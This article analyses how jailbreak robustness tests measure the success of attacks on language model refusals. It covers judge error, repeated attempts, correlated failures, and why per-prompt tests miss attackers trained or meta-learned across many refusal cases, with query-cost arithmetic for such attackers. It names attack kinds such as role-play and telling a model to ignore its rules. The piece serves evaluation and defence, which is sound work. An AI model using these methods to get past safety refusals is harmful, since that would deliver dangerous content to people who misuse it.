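# Meta-learned attackers and the limits of per-prompt robustness testing

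## Refusals, robustness tests and learning to learn

Developers train language models to answer almost any written request, but to refuse some. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, usually because its developer considers the content harmful, such as a way to make a chemical weapon or a plan for stalking a former partner. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model supply what it would otherwise refuse. A robustness test measures how well a model's refusals hold up against jailbreaks.

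Much of the research on attackers covers both jailbreaks and the related problem of prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intentions the attack subverts. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's developer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider turns the system against its user by planting instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Jailbreaks are the attacks that target refusals, so results on prompt injection apply to refusals only by analogy.

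Responses can be hard to classify as either refusal or compliance. A model may open with a disclaimer and then give working instructions, or sound cooperative and offer nothing useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, scores each response from 0 to 2 on legitimization, which is whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and on enablement, which is whether it gives the user material help in carrying out the act. A clear refusal scores 0 on both. A response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, a combination that a single refused-or-complied label would hide. Some developers have also trained models to answer only the harmless part of a request that has both legitimate and harmful uses, which makes responses still harder to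 classify.

### From refusal case to score

The tester starts with a refusal case, a harmful request that the model should refuse. An attacker (a person, a program or another model) rewrites the request. The target, which is the model or deployed system under test, responds to the rewritten version. A judge, either a person or a model with a scoring guide, decides whether the response is a harmful success. After doing this for many refusal cases, the tester reports the attack success rate, which is the share of cases on which the attacker succeeded under a stated budget and judge. The budget limits the queries, computing or money the attacker may use.

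The MLCommons benchmark is a convenient example because Maple and colleagues describe each step. They began with roughly 12,000 prompts and ran them unaltered on 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models gave an unsafe response, which showed that the prompt could elicit something harmful. Among those, they favoured prompts that most models handled safely, because an attack can only overcome a refusal if the model refuses the plain prompt. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the 75 best candidates in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264 refusal cases. The team gave each case to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), both unaltered and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques.

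The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the rewritten ones. The attacks therefore added about seven and a half points, which could not have been measured without the plain run. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues leave open whether those models are robust, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak whatever its content. Errors in the judging could also explain the drop.

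Those percentages are shares of responses, whereas an attack success rate is normally a share of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name misleads people on this point. A goal counts as a success if the attacker got the harmful content requested, and studies differ in how many tries they allow. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

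The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same model. It reported a success rate of 89% for a method that could pick the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a method that had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up, and recorded at least one success on 83% of them, partly because many of the requests were barely harmful. An attack success rate means very little without the number of attempts allowed per request.

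Judges add errors of their own. Let α be the true success rate. A judge that catches a fraction TPR of the real successes, and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the failures, will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two targets each comply with exactly half the requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each target, the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second is safer.

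The evidence so far suggests that automated judges tend to overstate attack success. Maple and colleagues found that their model judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with human raters and found that the judges can overstate attack success by up to 213%, reporting about three times the rate the humans did.

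### Four kinds of attacker

Tests also differ in who or what plays the attacker. A static attack rewrites the request in a fixed way, regardless of how the target answers. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, testers prepare the prompts in advance and send each one in a single self-contained exchange.

A fresh search runs a new optimization for each refusal case, trying candidates and adjusting them based on the results. This can take many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method runs for 500 steps with 512 queries to the target at each step. That comes to 256,000 queries for one short string of text.

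Developers make a trained attacker by updating a model's weights on many refusal cases, then use it on others. Limbach and colleagues trained one on 60 harmful behaviours and tested it on 40 held-out ones, though their method can also work on a single behaviour at a time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) also describes an internal attacker, which the company trained against a collection of defending models that were learning to resist it. The published results concern prompt injection.

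Human attackers, or red-teamers, work by ingenuity and trial and error. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, and people succeeded on every scenario, while the static attack succeeded on none. But OpenAI describes human red-teaming as time-intensive and hard to scale, and says it cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. A human red-teamer also remembers what worked before, so even a test that presents its refusal cases one by one may involve an attacker who learns from each.

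An attacker that responds to its target can also be adaptive, meaning that someone has adjusted it to the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Their result shows what is possible when an attacker fits the attack to the defence and devotes heavy resources to it. Whether an attacker gains by carrying lessons from one refusal case to the next is a separate question, which meta-learning research studies in its general form.

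### Learning across tasks

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means using experience of many tasks to learn a new task of the same kind faster. Someone who hires a different car every week does this without noticing. Each car is a task in which the driver has to find the lights, the wipers, reverse gear and the clutch's biting point. Working these out in one car is the inner loop, and getting better at working them out over months of different cars is the outer loop. After thirty cars, the driver has probably forgotten where the wiper switch was in the ninth, but knows which stalk to try first in the next one.

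A common example in machine learning is image classification from very few pictures. One task might be to tell five species of bird apart, given five labelled photographs of each. The next might be to do the same for five makes of lorry. A network that starts from random weights will learn very little from 25 photographs. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, looks for starting weights that let the network learn a new task from that many.

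In MAML's inner loop, the network begins each task *i* from the same shared weights θ and takes one or more small steps that reduce its error on that task, L*ᵢ*. With a single step of size η, the adapted weights are

θ*ᵢ* = θ − η∇L*ᵢ*(θ).

In the outer loop, the algorithm tests each adapted network on more photographs from the same task, then adjusts θ to reduce the total error after adaptation, ΣL*ᵢ*(θ*ᵢ*). The shared weights only have to be a good starting point and need not classify anything well themselves. Because the outer loop reduces the total error across tasks, it can settle on a starting point that works well for most tasks but badly for a few unusual ones.

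The driver and the network each bring a prior to a new task. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the data. Here it means, more loosely, whatever a solver has kept from earlier tasks that leads it to try some solutions before others. The driver's prior is a set of expectations about stalks and pedals, and MAML's is the starting weights. A prior saves time when the new task resembles the old ones but can waste it otherwise, as when a driver in an unfamiliar car turns on the windscreen wipers instead of the indicator.

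In meta-learning terms, each refusal case is a task. The inner loop is the attacker's work on one case, and the outer loop is its training across many cases. The prior is stored in the trained attacker's weights, which make some rewritings of a new request more likely than others. Every search has some prior, and even an ordinary language model used to rewrite requests has one from its training text. The useful comparison is therefore between an attacker that has learned from other refusal cases and one that has not.

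Not all trained attackers meet the strict definition of meta-learning. MAML trains a model to adapt quickly, so it always involves some work on the new task. Many trained attackers instead learn one way of responding to all their training cases, then rewrite a new request directly, with little or no further search. This is amortization, which means training a shared solver once so that each later problem takes little computation. Both kinds of attacker apply what they learned from other requests to a new one.

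### The argument for testing with trained attackers

Most robustness tests are per-prompt tests, which attack each refusal case separately and carry nothing over to the next. The argument for adding trained attackers to these tests has four premises.

1. **A prior learned across tasks can beat a fresh search within a realistic budget.** This is a claim about learning and search in general. It compares what the two achieve on a new task for the same spending on that task, with the cost of training counted separately.
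2. **Refusal cases have enough in common for such a prior to exist.** What gets a target to comply with one harmful request must also improve the odds on others. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most requests in a domain.
3. **Trained attackers do expose failures that per-prompt tests miss.** This is a claim about results on actual targets, and it requires harmful successes on refusal cases where a per-prompt test had found none.
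4. **Attackers who matter could use one.** People with the motive to misuse a model must be able to train such an attacker, obtain one, or get the same advantage by other means.

If all four premises are true, a target can do well on per-prompt tests and still have failures within the reach of people who would exploit them. Evaluations should therefore include trained attackers.

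## What testing one prompt at a time measures

In a per-prompt test, the attacker works on one refusal case at a time. It has a separate budget for each case, and the judge scores the outcome. Before the next case, the tester resets the attacker to its starting state, which includes its methods, its instructions and, if it is a model, its weights. The attack on a case can therefore depend on the request, the starting state, the budget and the target's answers to earlier attempts on that case, but not on anything that happened in other cases.

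A per-prompt test in the full sense also requires that nobody has fitted the attacker's starting state to other refusal cases. Suppose a tester trains an attacker on 1,000 refusal cases, freezes its weights and runs it on 200 others, resetting it each time. Resetting stops the attacker from carrying anything from one of the 200 cases to the next, but the attacker still starts each case with what it learned from the 1,000. Real tests meet the requirement only roughly, because people who design jailbreaks learn from the requests they have already tried.

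### Three meanings of independence

Testers who call test cases independent can mean three different things. They may mean that the attacker optimizes separately for each case, rather than optimizing one attack over many requests at once, as in a search for a universal jailbreak. They may mean that the attacker has no memory, so a trick that worked on case 12 can't be carried over to case 13. Or they may mean statistical independence, where, once the overall success rate is known, the outcome of one case gives no information about the outcome of another.

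A test can have one of these properties without the others. A human red-teamer who works down a list of requests optimizes for each one separately, but remembers earlier attempts. A static attack has no memory, yet its results can be strongly correlated across requests, because role-play that works on a target for one request will often work for similar requests.

Memory also affects what counts as one observation. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

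Researchers often just assume that prompts are statistically independent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, states that its significance tests treat prompts as independent. Few papers run such tests at all; the review in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found statistical tests of attack success rates in only about 5% of the papers it covered.

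### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain attack success rates by comparison with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients, and the two percentages are estimates of survival rates in that wider population. An attack success rate is also an estimate. To say what it estimates, the tester has to specify a threat model, which has three parts:

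- **Success criteria** define which responses count as harmful successes. The judge applies them, with errors.
- **The goal distribution** is the range of harmful requests the tester wants to draw conclusions about, with a weight on each kind. The refusal cases are a sample from it.
- **Conditions** cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as how many attempts it gets and whether it developed the attack on this target or another model.

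Together these define a population quantity, the probability that an attack made under those conditions meets the criteria on a request drawn from that distribution.

Comparing two success rates has two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the population quantities they estimate are worth comparing. For example, three-year survival on one drug isn't worth comparing with two-year survival on another, however large the trial. In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points, while in version 1.0 they raised it by 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against interpreting the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, refusal cases, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

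The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each score must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had classed as prohibited political activity. A compliant answer would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence of political misuse.

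What an attacker has learned from other refusal cases is one of the test conditions. Tests with memoryless and trained attackers therefore estimate different quantities, even with the same target, cases and judge. Which quantity matters depends on who is likely to attack the system. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that papers use "attack success rate" both for results on the requests used to develop an attack and for results on new requests. This difference is crucial when the attacker is trained.

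### How repeated attempts change the quantity

The result also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Attempts (*n*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. They recorded no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, a judge model found at least one success on 50% of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at about 42%. A cruder test, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, but some of those responses were incoherent.

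The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewords the request over several rounds with one that wraps it in fiction. Rewording led by 64% to 32% when it got five separate searches and the fiction attack got one response. When rewording got one search and the fiction attack got five responses, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The two setups differed in the structure of the search as well as the number of attempts, so the comparison does not isolate either effect.

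The formula requires the chance of success on each request, which an average across requests does not give. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, lists a "Chance of a break within one attempt" of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If every request had a 5.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 95% of requests would succeed within 50 attempts. But if 5.7% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, only 5.7% would succeed within 50 attempts.

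Real attacks vary considerably in how reliably they work. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times and found that a large group almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. This variation had a visible effect when Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of a model's output. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, but the share of requests for which at least one of 49 attempts succeeded rose, because more requests had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one.

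A stricter definition of success, by contrast, lowers scores. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak prompt had to work more than once.

### The MLCommons benchmark as a per-prompt test

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026, is close to a pure per-prompt test because its attacks are static and each prompt is a self-contained exchange. The team prepared 12 attacks for its 264 refusal cases but analysed only 11, because its judge could not assess one properly.

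Some learning across cases did go into the attacks. The team tried the documented versions of each attack on about 15 development requests against three models and kept the versions with the highest success rates. This was a small outer loop, run by hand and finished before the test began. One of the three models was also among the eight systems tested, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that its results may look worse as a result.

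The team took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing its own, and aimed for representative coverage of known techniques. It sorted the attacks by mechanism so that readers can see which kinds the benchmark covers and later releases can choose attacks on a consistent basis. MLCommons keeps the chosen attacks secret so that developers cannot train their models to resist only those. Some attacks are built by querying a model repeatedly until an attack succeeds, which tunes the prompts to that model's weaknesses and would make testing it unfair. The team's rule is therefore not to test a model that was used to build an attack, although one such model was tested by mistake.

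Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index on December 1, also describes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Known attacks work well for ranking systems because each one can face the same prompts, but a test limited to them misses adaptive attacks.

Unsafe responses rose to 18.65% overall, but the results varied widely by topic, type of attack and system. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time (3 of 192), while the attacked versions drew them 16.67% of the time. For sexual content, the rate fell under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Role-play and template attacks averaged 35.7%, whereas attacks that disguised the text or told the model to ignore its rules averaged between 12% and 15%. The three systems that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and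 Kimi K2.6.

The overall rate also doesn't show how many cases an attacker could break. With 11 attacks per case, a rate of 18.65% averages about two unsafe responses per case on each system. The same 18.65% of cases could have failed under every attack, or the failures could have been spread so that every case broke at least once. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) studied variants of two attack methods and found that the best single variant missed requests that other variants broke. A developer who fixed only the failures exposed by the best variant would leave the others in place.

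The judge's errors add further uncertainty. On a set of responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the benchmark's responses, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of them even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, so the absolute percentages are less trustworthy than the differences between systems, as long as the judge errs about equally on each.

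### What zero successes establish

If an attacker's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails on all *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence when every attack has failed. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is about 1.1% for 264 cases and 0.57% for the 520 cases in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

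Passing every case is weak evidence against rare failures. Kaur calculates that a target with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of completing 520 cases without a failure. If the rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be only 0.5%.

The upper limit on the success rate applies only to the attacker tested and the number of attempts it had. In the Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, zero successes on 50 requests put the limit at about 6% for a single attempt. With 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on about half. These results are compatible because a small chance of success on each attempt can become a large chance over many attempts.

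Changing the attacker can matter even more. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in tests covering cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The same model was among those that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different requests, attacks and judges, but a reader who saw only the MLCommons result could easily have thought the model robust. One of the successful jailbreaks was already public and worked without changes, although it had been written for the model's predecessor. A different static attack was therefore enough to break the model, without an attacker that learns across cases.

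The rule of three also assumes that the refusal cases are a random sample of the requests that matter. Maple and colleagues say theirs are not a random sample of each hazard, so a limit calculated from them strictly applies only to requests selected in the same way.

### When failures are correlated

If the MLCommons team applied all 11 attacks to all 264 cases, as its published percentages suggest, each system gave 2,904 responses under attack. These responses are not independent evidence, because several attacks will probably succeed on a request that a system is inclined to answer, and most will probably fail on one that it firmly refuses.

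The standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of responses per case and *r* is the correlation between responses to the same case. With *m* = 11 and an illustrative *r* of 0.3, the divisor is 4, and the 2,904 responses carry about as much information as 726 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent responses would be 2,904 if *r* were 0 and only 264 if *r* were 1, since every attack on a case would then give the same result.

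For a system with an unsafe-response rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.5 percentage points if the responses are treated as independent, and about ±2.9 points if *r* is 0.3. A three-point difference between two systems might look clear under the first calculation but not under the second.

Kaur cautions that the correction only approximates the variance and that testers should not put the reduced number into an exact confidence interval. For results with few or no successes, a statistical model that includes the correlation directly is safer. With either method, testers need to report whether they counted requests or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude 2 model gave harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so readers cannot tell from this figure what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

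The attacks may also overlap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, breaks each jailbreak into its component techniques and gives less weight to jailbreaks that share them. If all attacks have equal weight and every pair overlaps equally, its formula reduces to the one above. Eleven attacks with an overlap of 0.3 would count as fewer than three distinct ones. Adding refusal cases would not help, because testing more requests with the same attacks gives little evidence of how the system would handle a different one.

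### Claims that a per-prompt score supports

A successful attack provides the firmest result, because a harmful response confirmed by a person proves that the target can fail in that way, however the tester chose the cases. Testers can also use per-prompt scores to rank systems, or to compare one system before and after a change, if the cases, attacks, number of attempts and judge were the same and the judge was about equally accurate on each system or version. If no attack succeeds, testers can set an upper limit on the failure rate for the attacker tested.

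Per-prompt test results do not extend to an attacker with more attempts or better methods, as Nasr and colleagues showed with defences that had reported attack success rates near zero. They also do not extend to an attacker that learns from other cases, and even a very large per-prompt test would not help with that.

Suppose two targets, A and B, are each tested on 100 refusal cases with 20 attempts per case. Each attempt is a random rewriting of the request, and one rewriting in 200 works. The rewritings that work are different for each case on A but the same for all 100 cases on B. An attacker that starts over on each case has a 1 − (199/200)²⁰ chance of breaking it, or about 9.5%, so A and B get the same expected score. The outcomes are also statistically independent on both targets, because each search is a new random draw.

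An attacker with memory would still score about 9.5% on target A, because a rewriting that works on one case doesn't help on the next. On target B, it would need about 200 attempts, the number allowed for ten cases, to find a rewriting that works. It could then use it on every remaining case and score about 90% overall.

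## When a prior learned across tasks beats a fresh search

On target B, the same rewriting worked on every case, so an attacker with memory could search once and reuse the result. Most families of problems have no single answer that solves every problem. But amortization, which spreads the effort of searching across many problems, can still help if the best answer changes predictably from one problem to the next, because a shared solver can learn the pattern.

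### One solver for many problems

Let *s*(*a*, *x*) be the score of answer *a* on problem *x*. For an attacker, *x* is a refusal case, *a* is a rewriting, and the score is the chance that the target complies. A fresh search looks for the highest-scoring *a* for each *x* separately. Amortized optimization instead trains one map *A* from problems to answers to maximize the average of *s*(*A*(*x*), *x*) over many problems.

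Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes two ways to train the map. A developer can solve many problems by conventional means and teach the map to copy the solutions, or can adjust the map directly to raise its scores, which requires a way to score answers but no solved examples. In one comparison by Amos, the trained map solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, excluding training time, while a standard optimizer took 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality.

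A map like this produces a solution without trying anything on the new problem. An attacker built this way would send one rewrite of each request and ignore the target's reply. Other methods learn only part of the solution and search for the rest on each new problem.

MAML learns the weights from which a model starts adapting to a new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* and found that its starting weights substantially outperformed ordinary pretrained ones in reinforcement learning experiments. Training takes a lot of computation, because the outer loop has to work out how each change to the starting weights would alter the result of the inner loop's steps.

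A learned optimizer goes further and replaces the search procedure itself. Ordinary gradient descent changes a network's weights θ by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a second, small network *g* to choose each step:

θ*ₜ*₊₁ = θ*ₜ* + *g*(∇*f*(θ*ₜ*), φ).

Here *f* is the error to reduce and φ is the weights of *g*, which the outer loop adjusts. The team trained *g* on 100-step runs of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. On new runs, *g* beat four standard optimizers, even though the team had tuned the step size of each. It still beat them when the runs lasted 200 steps. The equivalent attacker would learn to revise a failed rewrite based on the target's reply.

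### The limit on any shared solver

A shared solver cannot beat an unlimited search, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let *s*\*(*x*) be the best score that any answer achieves on problem *x*. The shared solver's answer *A*(*x*) is one of the possible answers, so its score is at most *s*\*(*x*). A fresh search with a limited budget returns some answer *b*(*x*), whose score is also at most *s*\*(*x*). The shared solver's lead over the search is

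*s*(*A*(*x*), *x*) − *s*(*b*(*x*), *x*) = [*s*\*(*x*) − *s*(*b*(*x*), *x*)] − [*s*\*(*x*) − *s*(*A*(*x*), *x*)].

The first bracket is how far the search falls short of the best answer, and the second is how far the shared solver does. The shared solver leads only when the search's shortfall is larger. Neither shortfall can be negative, so if the search finds the best answer, the shared solver can at most tie. The same holds for averages over many problems.

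With enough attempts, a fresh search over the same rewritings could find anything a trained attacker finds, but it may need far more attempts than any real budget allows. If one rewriting in a million works, random guessing takes a million attempts on average. A prior that raises the chance per attempt to one in a thousand cuts the average to a thousand.

The proof assumes that both methods choose from the same set of answers. A trained attacker that writes freely could beat even an exhaustive search that only adds short strings to the end of a request, because the search would never try most of the attacker's rewrites.

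### The amortization gap

The shared solver's shortfall, *s*\*(*x*) − *s*(*A*(*x*), *x*), is the amortization gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured it in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) for models that learn to generate images from short numerical codes. For each image, such a model needs a probability distribution over the codes that could have produced it. Finding the best distribution is an optimization problem, which an encoder network normally solves for any image in a single pass.

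Cremer and colleagues optimized separately for each image until the score stopped improving, then compared the result with the encoder's answer. They also estimated how far the optimized answer fell short of the true optimum. This shortfall, called the approximation gap, arises because the model can choose only from a restricted family of distributions.

| Images | Amortization gap (nats) | Approximation gap (nats) |
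|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.22 | 3.06 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 37.47 | 14.75 |

A nat is a unit of log-probability, so a gap of 1.34 nats means the encoder's output lowers the model's estimate of an image's probability by a factor of *e*^1.34, or about 3.8. The amortization gap grew as the images became more complex. On CIFAR-10 it made up 72% of the total shortfall, though that figure comes from only 100 images.

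The approximation gap has a counterpart in attacks. An attacker limited to certain kinds of rewriting will miss attacks that require other kinds, and neither training nor a longer search can make up for that.

A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 nats on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, but Cremer and colleagues took all these measurements on training images. On new Fashion-MNIST images, the larger encoder did clearly worse than a model with a more flexible family of distributions, because it had overfitted. An attacker's amortization gap could likewise look smaller on its own training cases than it is on new requests.

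### A learned start followed by search

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) plots how an encoder and gradient ascent each find a two-number code for a single handwritten digit. The encoder gets near the best answer in one pass. Gradient ascent from scratch takes many steps and is sensitive to step size, but it ends closer to the best answer. A solver can combine the two by starting the search from the encoder's answer.

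A search that starts from the shared solver's answer and never accepts a worse one always does at least as well as the solver alone. But it can do worse than a fresh search, because a bad starting point can lead to a dead end that a random start would have avoided.

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, tested all three approaches on artificial data from a known generator. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score was about 19.63. A fresh search of 20 steps scored 22.33, the encoder alone 21.77, and the combination 20.13. Since the encoder beat the fresh search, 20 steps had left the search well short of the best answers. The combination closed more than three quarters of the gap between the encoder's score and the best possible score.

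On images of handwritten characters, a combination with 10 search steps scored 90.20, slightly better than the 90.27 of a fresh search with 80 steps (lower is better). Each method also trained its own image generator, so the search alone may not explain the result.

The encoder's training mattered too. On a collection of questions from Yahoo, Kim and colleagues first trained an encoder without regard to the search that would follow. With 20 search steps added, it scored 330.5, barely better than the 330.8 of a fresh search. When they trained the encoder to provide a good start for those 20 steps, the score improved to 327.5. MAML uses the same principle. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), a review of the field, points out the drawback that every new problem again requires some optimization.

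### When training pays for itself

Training a shared solver is worthwhile only if the later savings exceed its cost. If a fresh search and the shared solver reach equally good answers, then

break-even number of cases = training cost ÷ (cost of a fresh search − cost of using the shared solver).

Suppose training an attacker takes 60,000 queries, a fresh search takes 500 per case, and the trained attacker needs 20 per case. The trained attacker then saves 480 queries per case, so the savings equal the queries used in training after 60,000 ÷ 480 = 125 cases.

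| New cases | Fresh search (total queries) | Trained attacker (total, with training) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 61,000 |
| 125 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 80,000 |

If the two methods succeed at different rates, the fair comparison is compute per success, counting only successes on new cases. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) points out that training has already found good solutions to the training tasks, so a learned optimizer has to make up for its training compute on other tasks.

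Amos warns that training a shared solver often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. VeLO, a learned optimizer, is an extreme case. Its training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts that at about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

Training a learned optimizer can also take little compute. The one in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took 0.87 GPU-hours to train, while tuning a standard optimizer for a single image classification task took 7.52. On those figures, the learned optimizer uses less compute from the first task on, although the paper does not present it as more accurate.

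### A meta attack on image classifiers

Researchers tried learned priors in attacks on image classifiers before they applied the idea to refusals. These attacks make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can see only the classifier's output scores has to find out which changes help by trial and error. One basic method tests each pixel value separately with two queries, or more than 20,000 queries for one small colour photograph.

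In *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined a learned starting point with a search. They used Reptile, a simplified relative of MAML, to train a network to predict which changes to an image would help fool a classifier. They trained it on 10,000 images and several classifiers whose inner workings they could see, treating each classifier as a separate task. They then attacked a classifier not used in training. The network proposed changes to each image, and every few steps the attacker used queries to test a limited number of pixel values and corrected the network with the results.

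The table compares average queries and success rates on 1,000 images with those of AutoZoom, which needed the fewest queries of the existing methods in most of the tests.

| Test | Meta attack | AutoZoom |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 749 queries, 100% | 2,412 queries, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 1,583 queries, 94% | 3,112 queries, 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, any wrong label | 3,278 queries, 99% | 8,904 queries, 100% |
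| CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong label | 3,667 queries, 93% | 9,082 queries, 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, a chosen wrong label | 11,498 queries, 54% | 53,778 queries, 87% |

The meta attack used 49% to 79% fewer queries, but in the hardest test it succeeded far less often. If failed attacks use as many queries as successful ones, it used about 21,300 queries per success in that test, compared with 61,800 for AutoZoom. Someone with a limited number of queries would prefer the meta attack, but AutoZoom would be the better choice for finding as many failures as possible.

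The learned prior explains only part of the reduction in queries. Du and colleagues also ran their attacker with random starting weights, keeping everything else the same. Compared with that version, meta-training cut queries by 30% on average and raised the success rate by 7%. The rest of the advantage over AutoZoom must come from other parts of the design, such as checking only some pixel values.

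Training on several classifiers was essential. In a separate comparison on MNIST, the meta-trained attacker averaged 1,103 queries, while a version trained on a single classifier averaged 1,899. The version with random weights averaged fewer, at 1,721, but succeeded on only 91% of the images. The network apparently did not transfer what it learned from one classifier to another.

The published query counts leave out training. That matters little if the attacker can see inside the training classifiers, because it can then calculate the helpful changes directly. Du and colleagues also trained a version on estimates that they obtained by querying four classifiers. It did almost as well, at 1,130 queries per image, but the estimates required many more queries during training. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a full estimate at two queries per pixel takes 1,568 queries. If the team made a full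 estimate for each of 10,000 images on all four classifiers, training took about 63 million queries. This version used 591 fewer queries per image than the random start, so it would have to attack about 106,000 images to make up for the training queries.

Better search methods can also erode the advantage of a learned prior, so a trained attacker that beats a crude search might not beat a well-designed one. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks on image classifiers, describes the Square attack, which appeared a few months after the meta attack. It places coloured squares on the image at random and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It involves no training, yet it needed far fewer queries than several earlier methods, including one that Du and colleagues had used for comparison. Its designers had noticed that square patches are especially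 effective against this type of classifier, so the method also has a prior, though one supplied by people.

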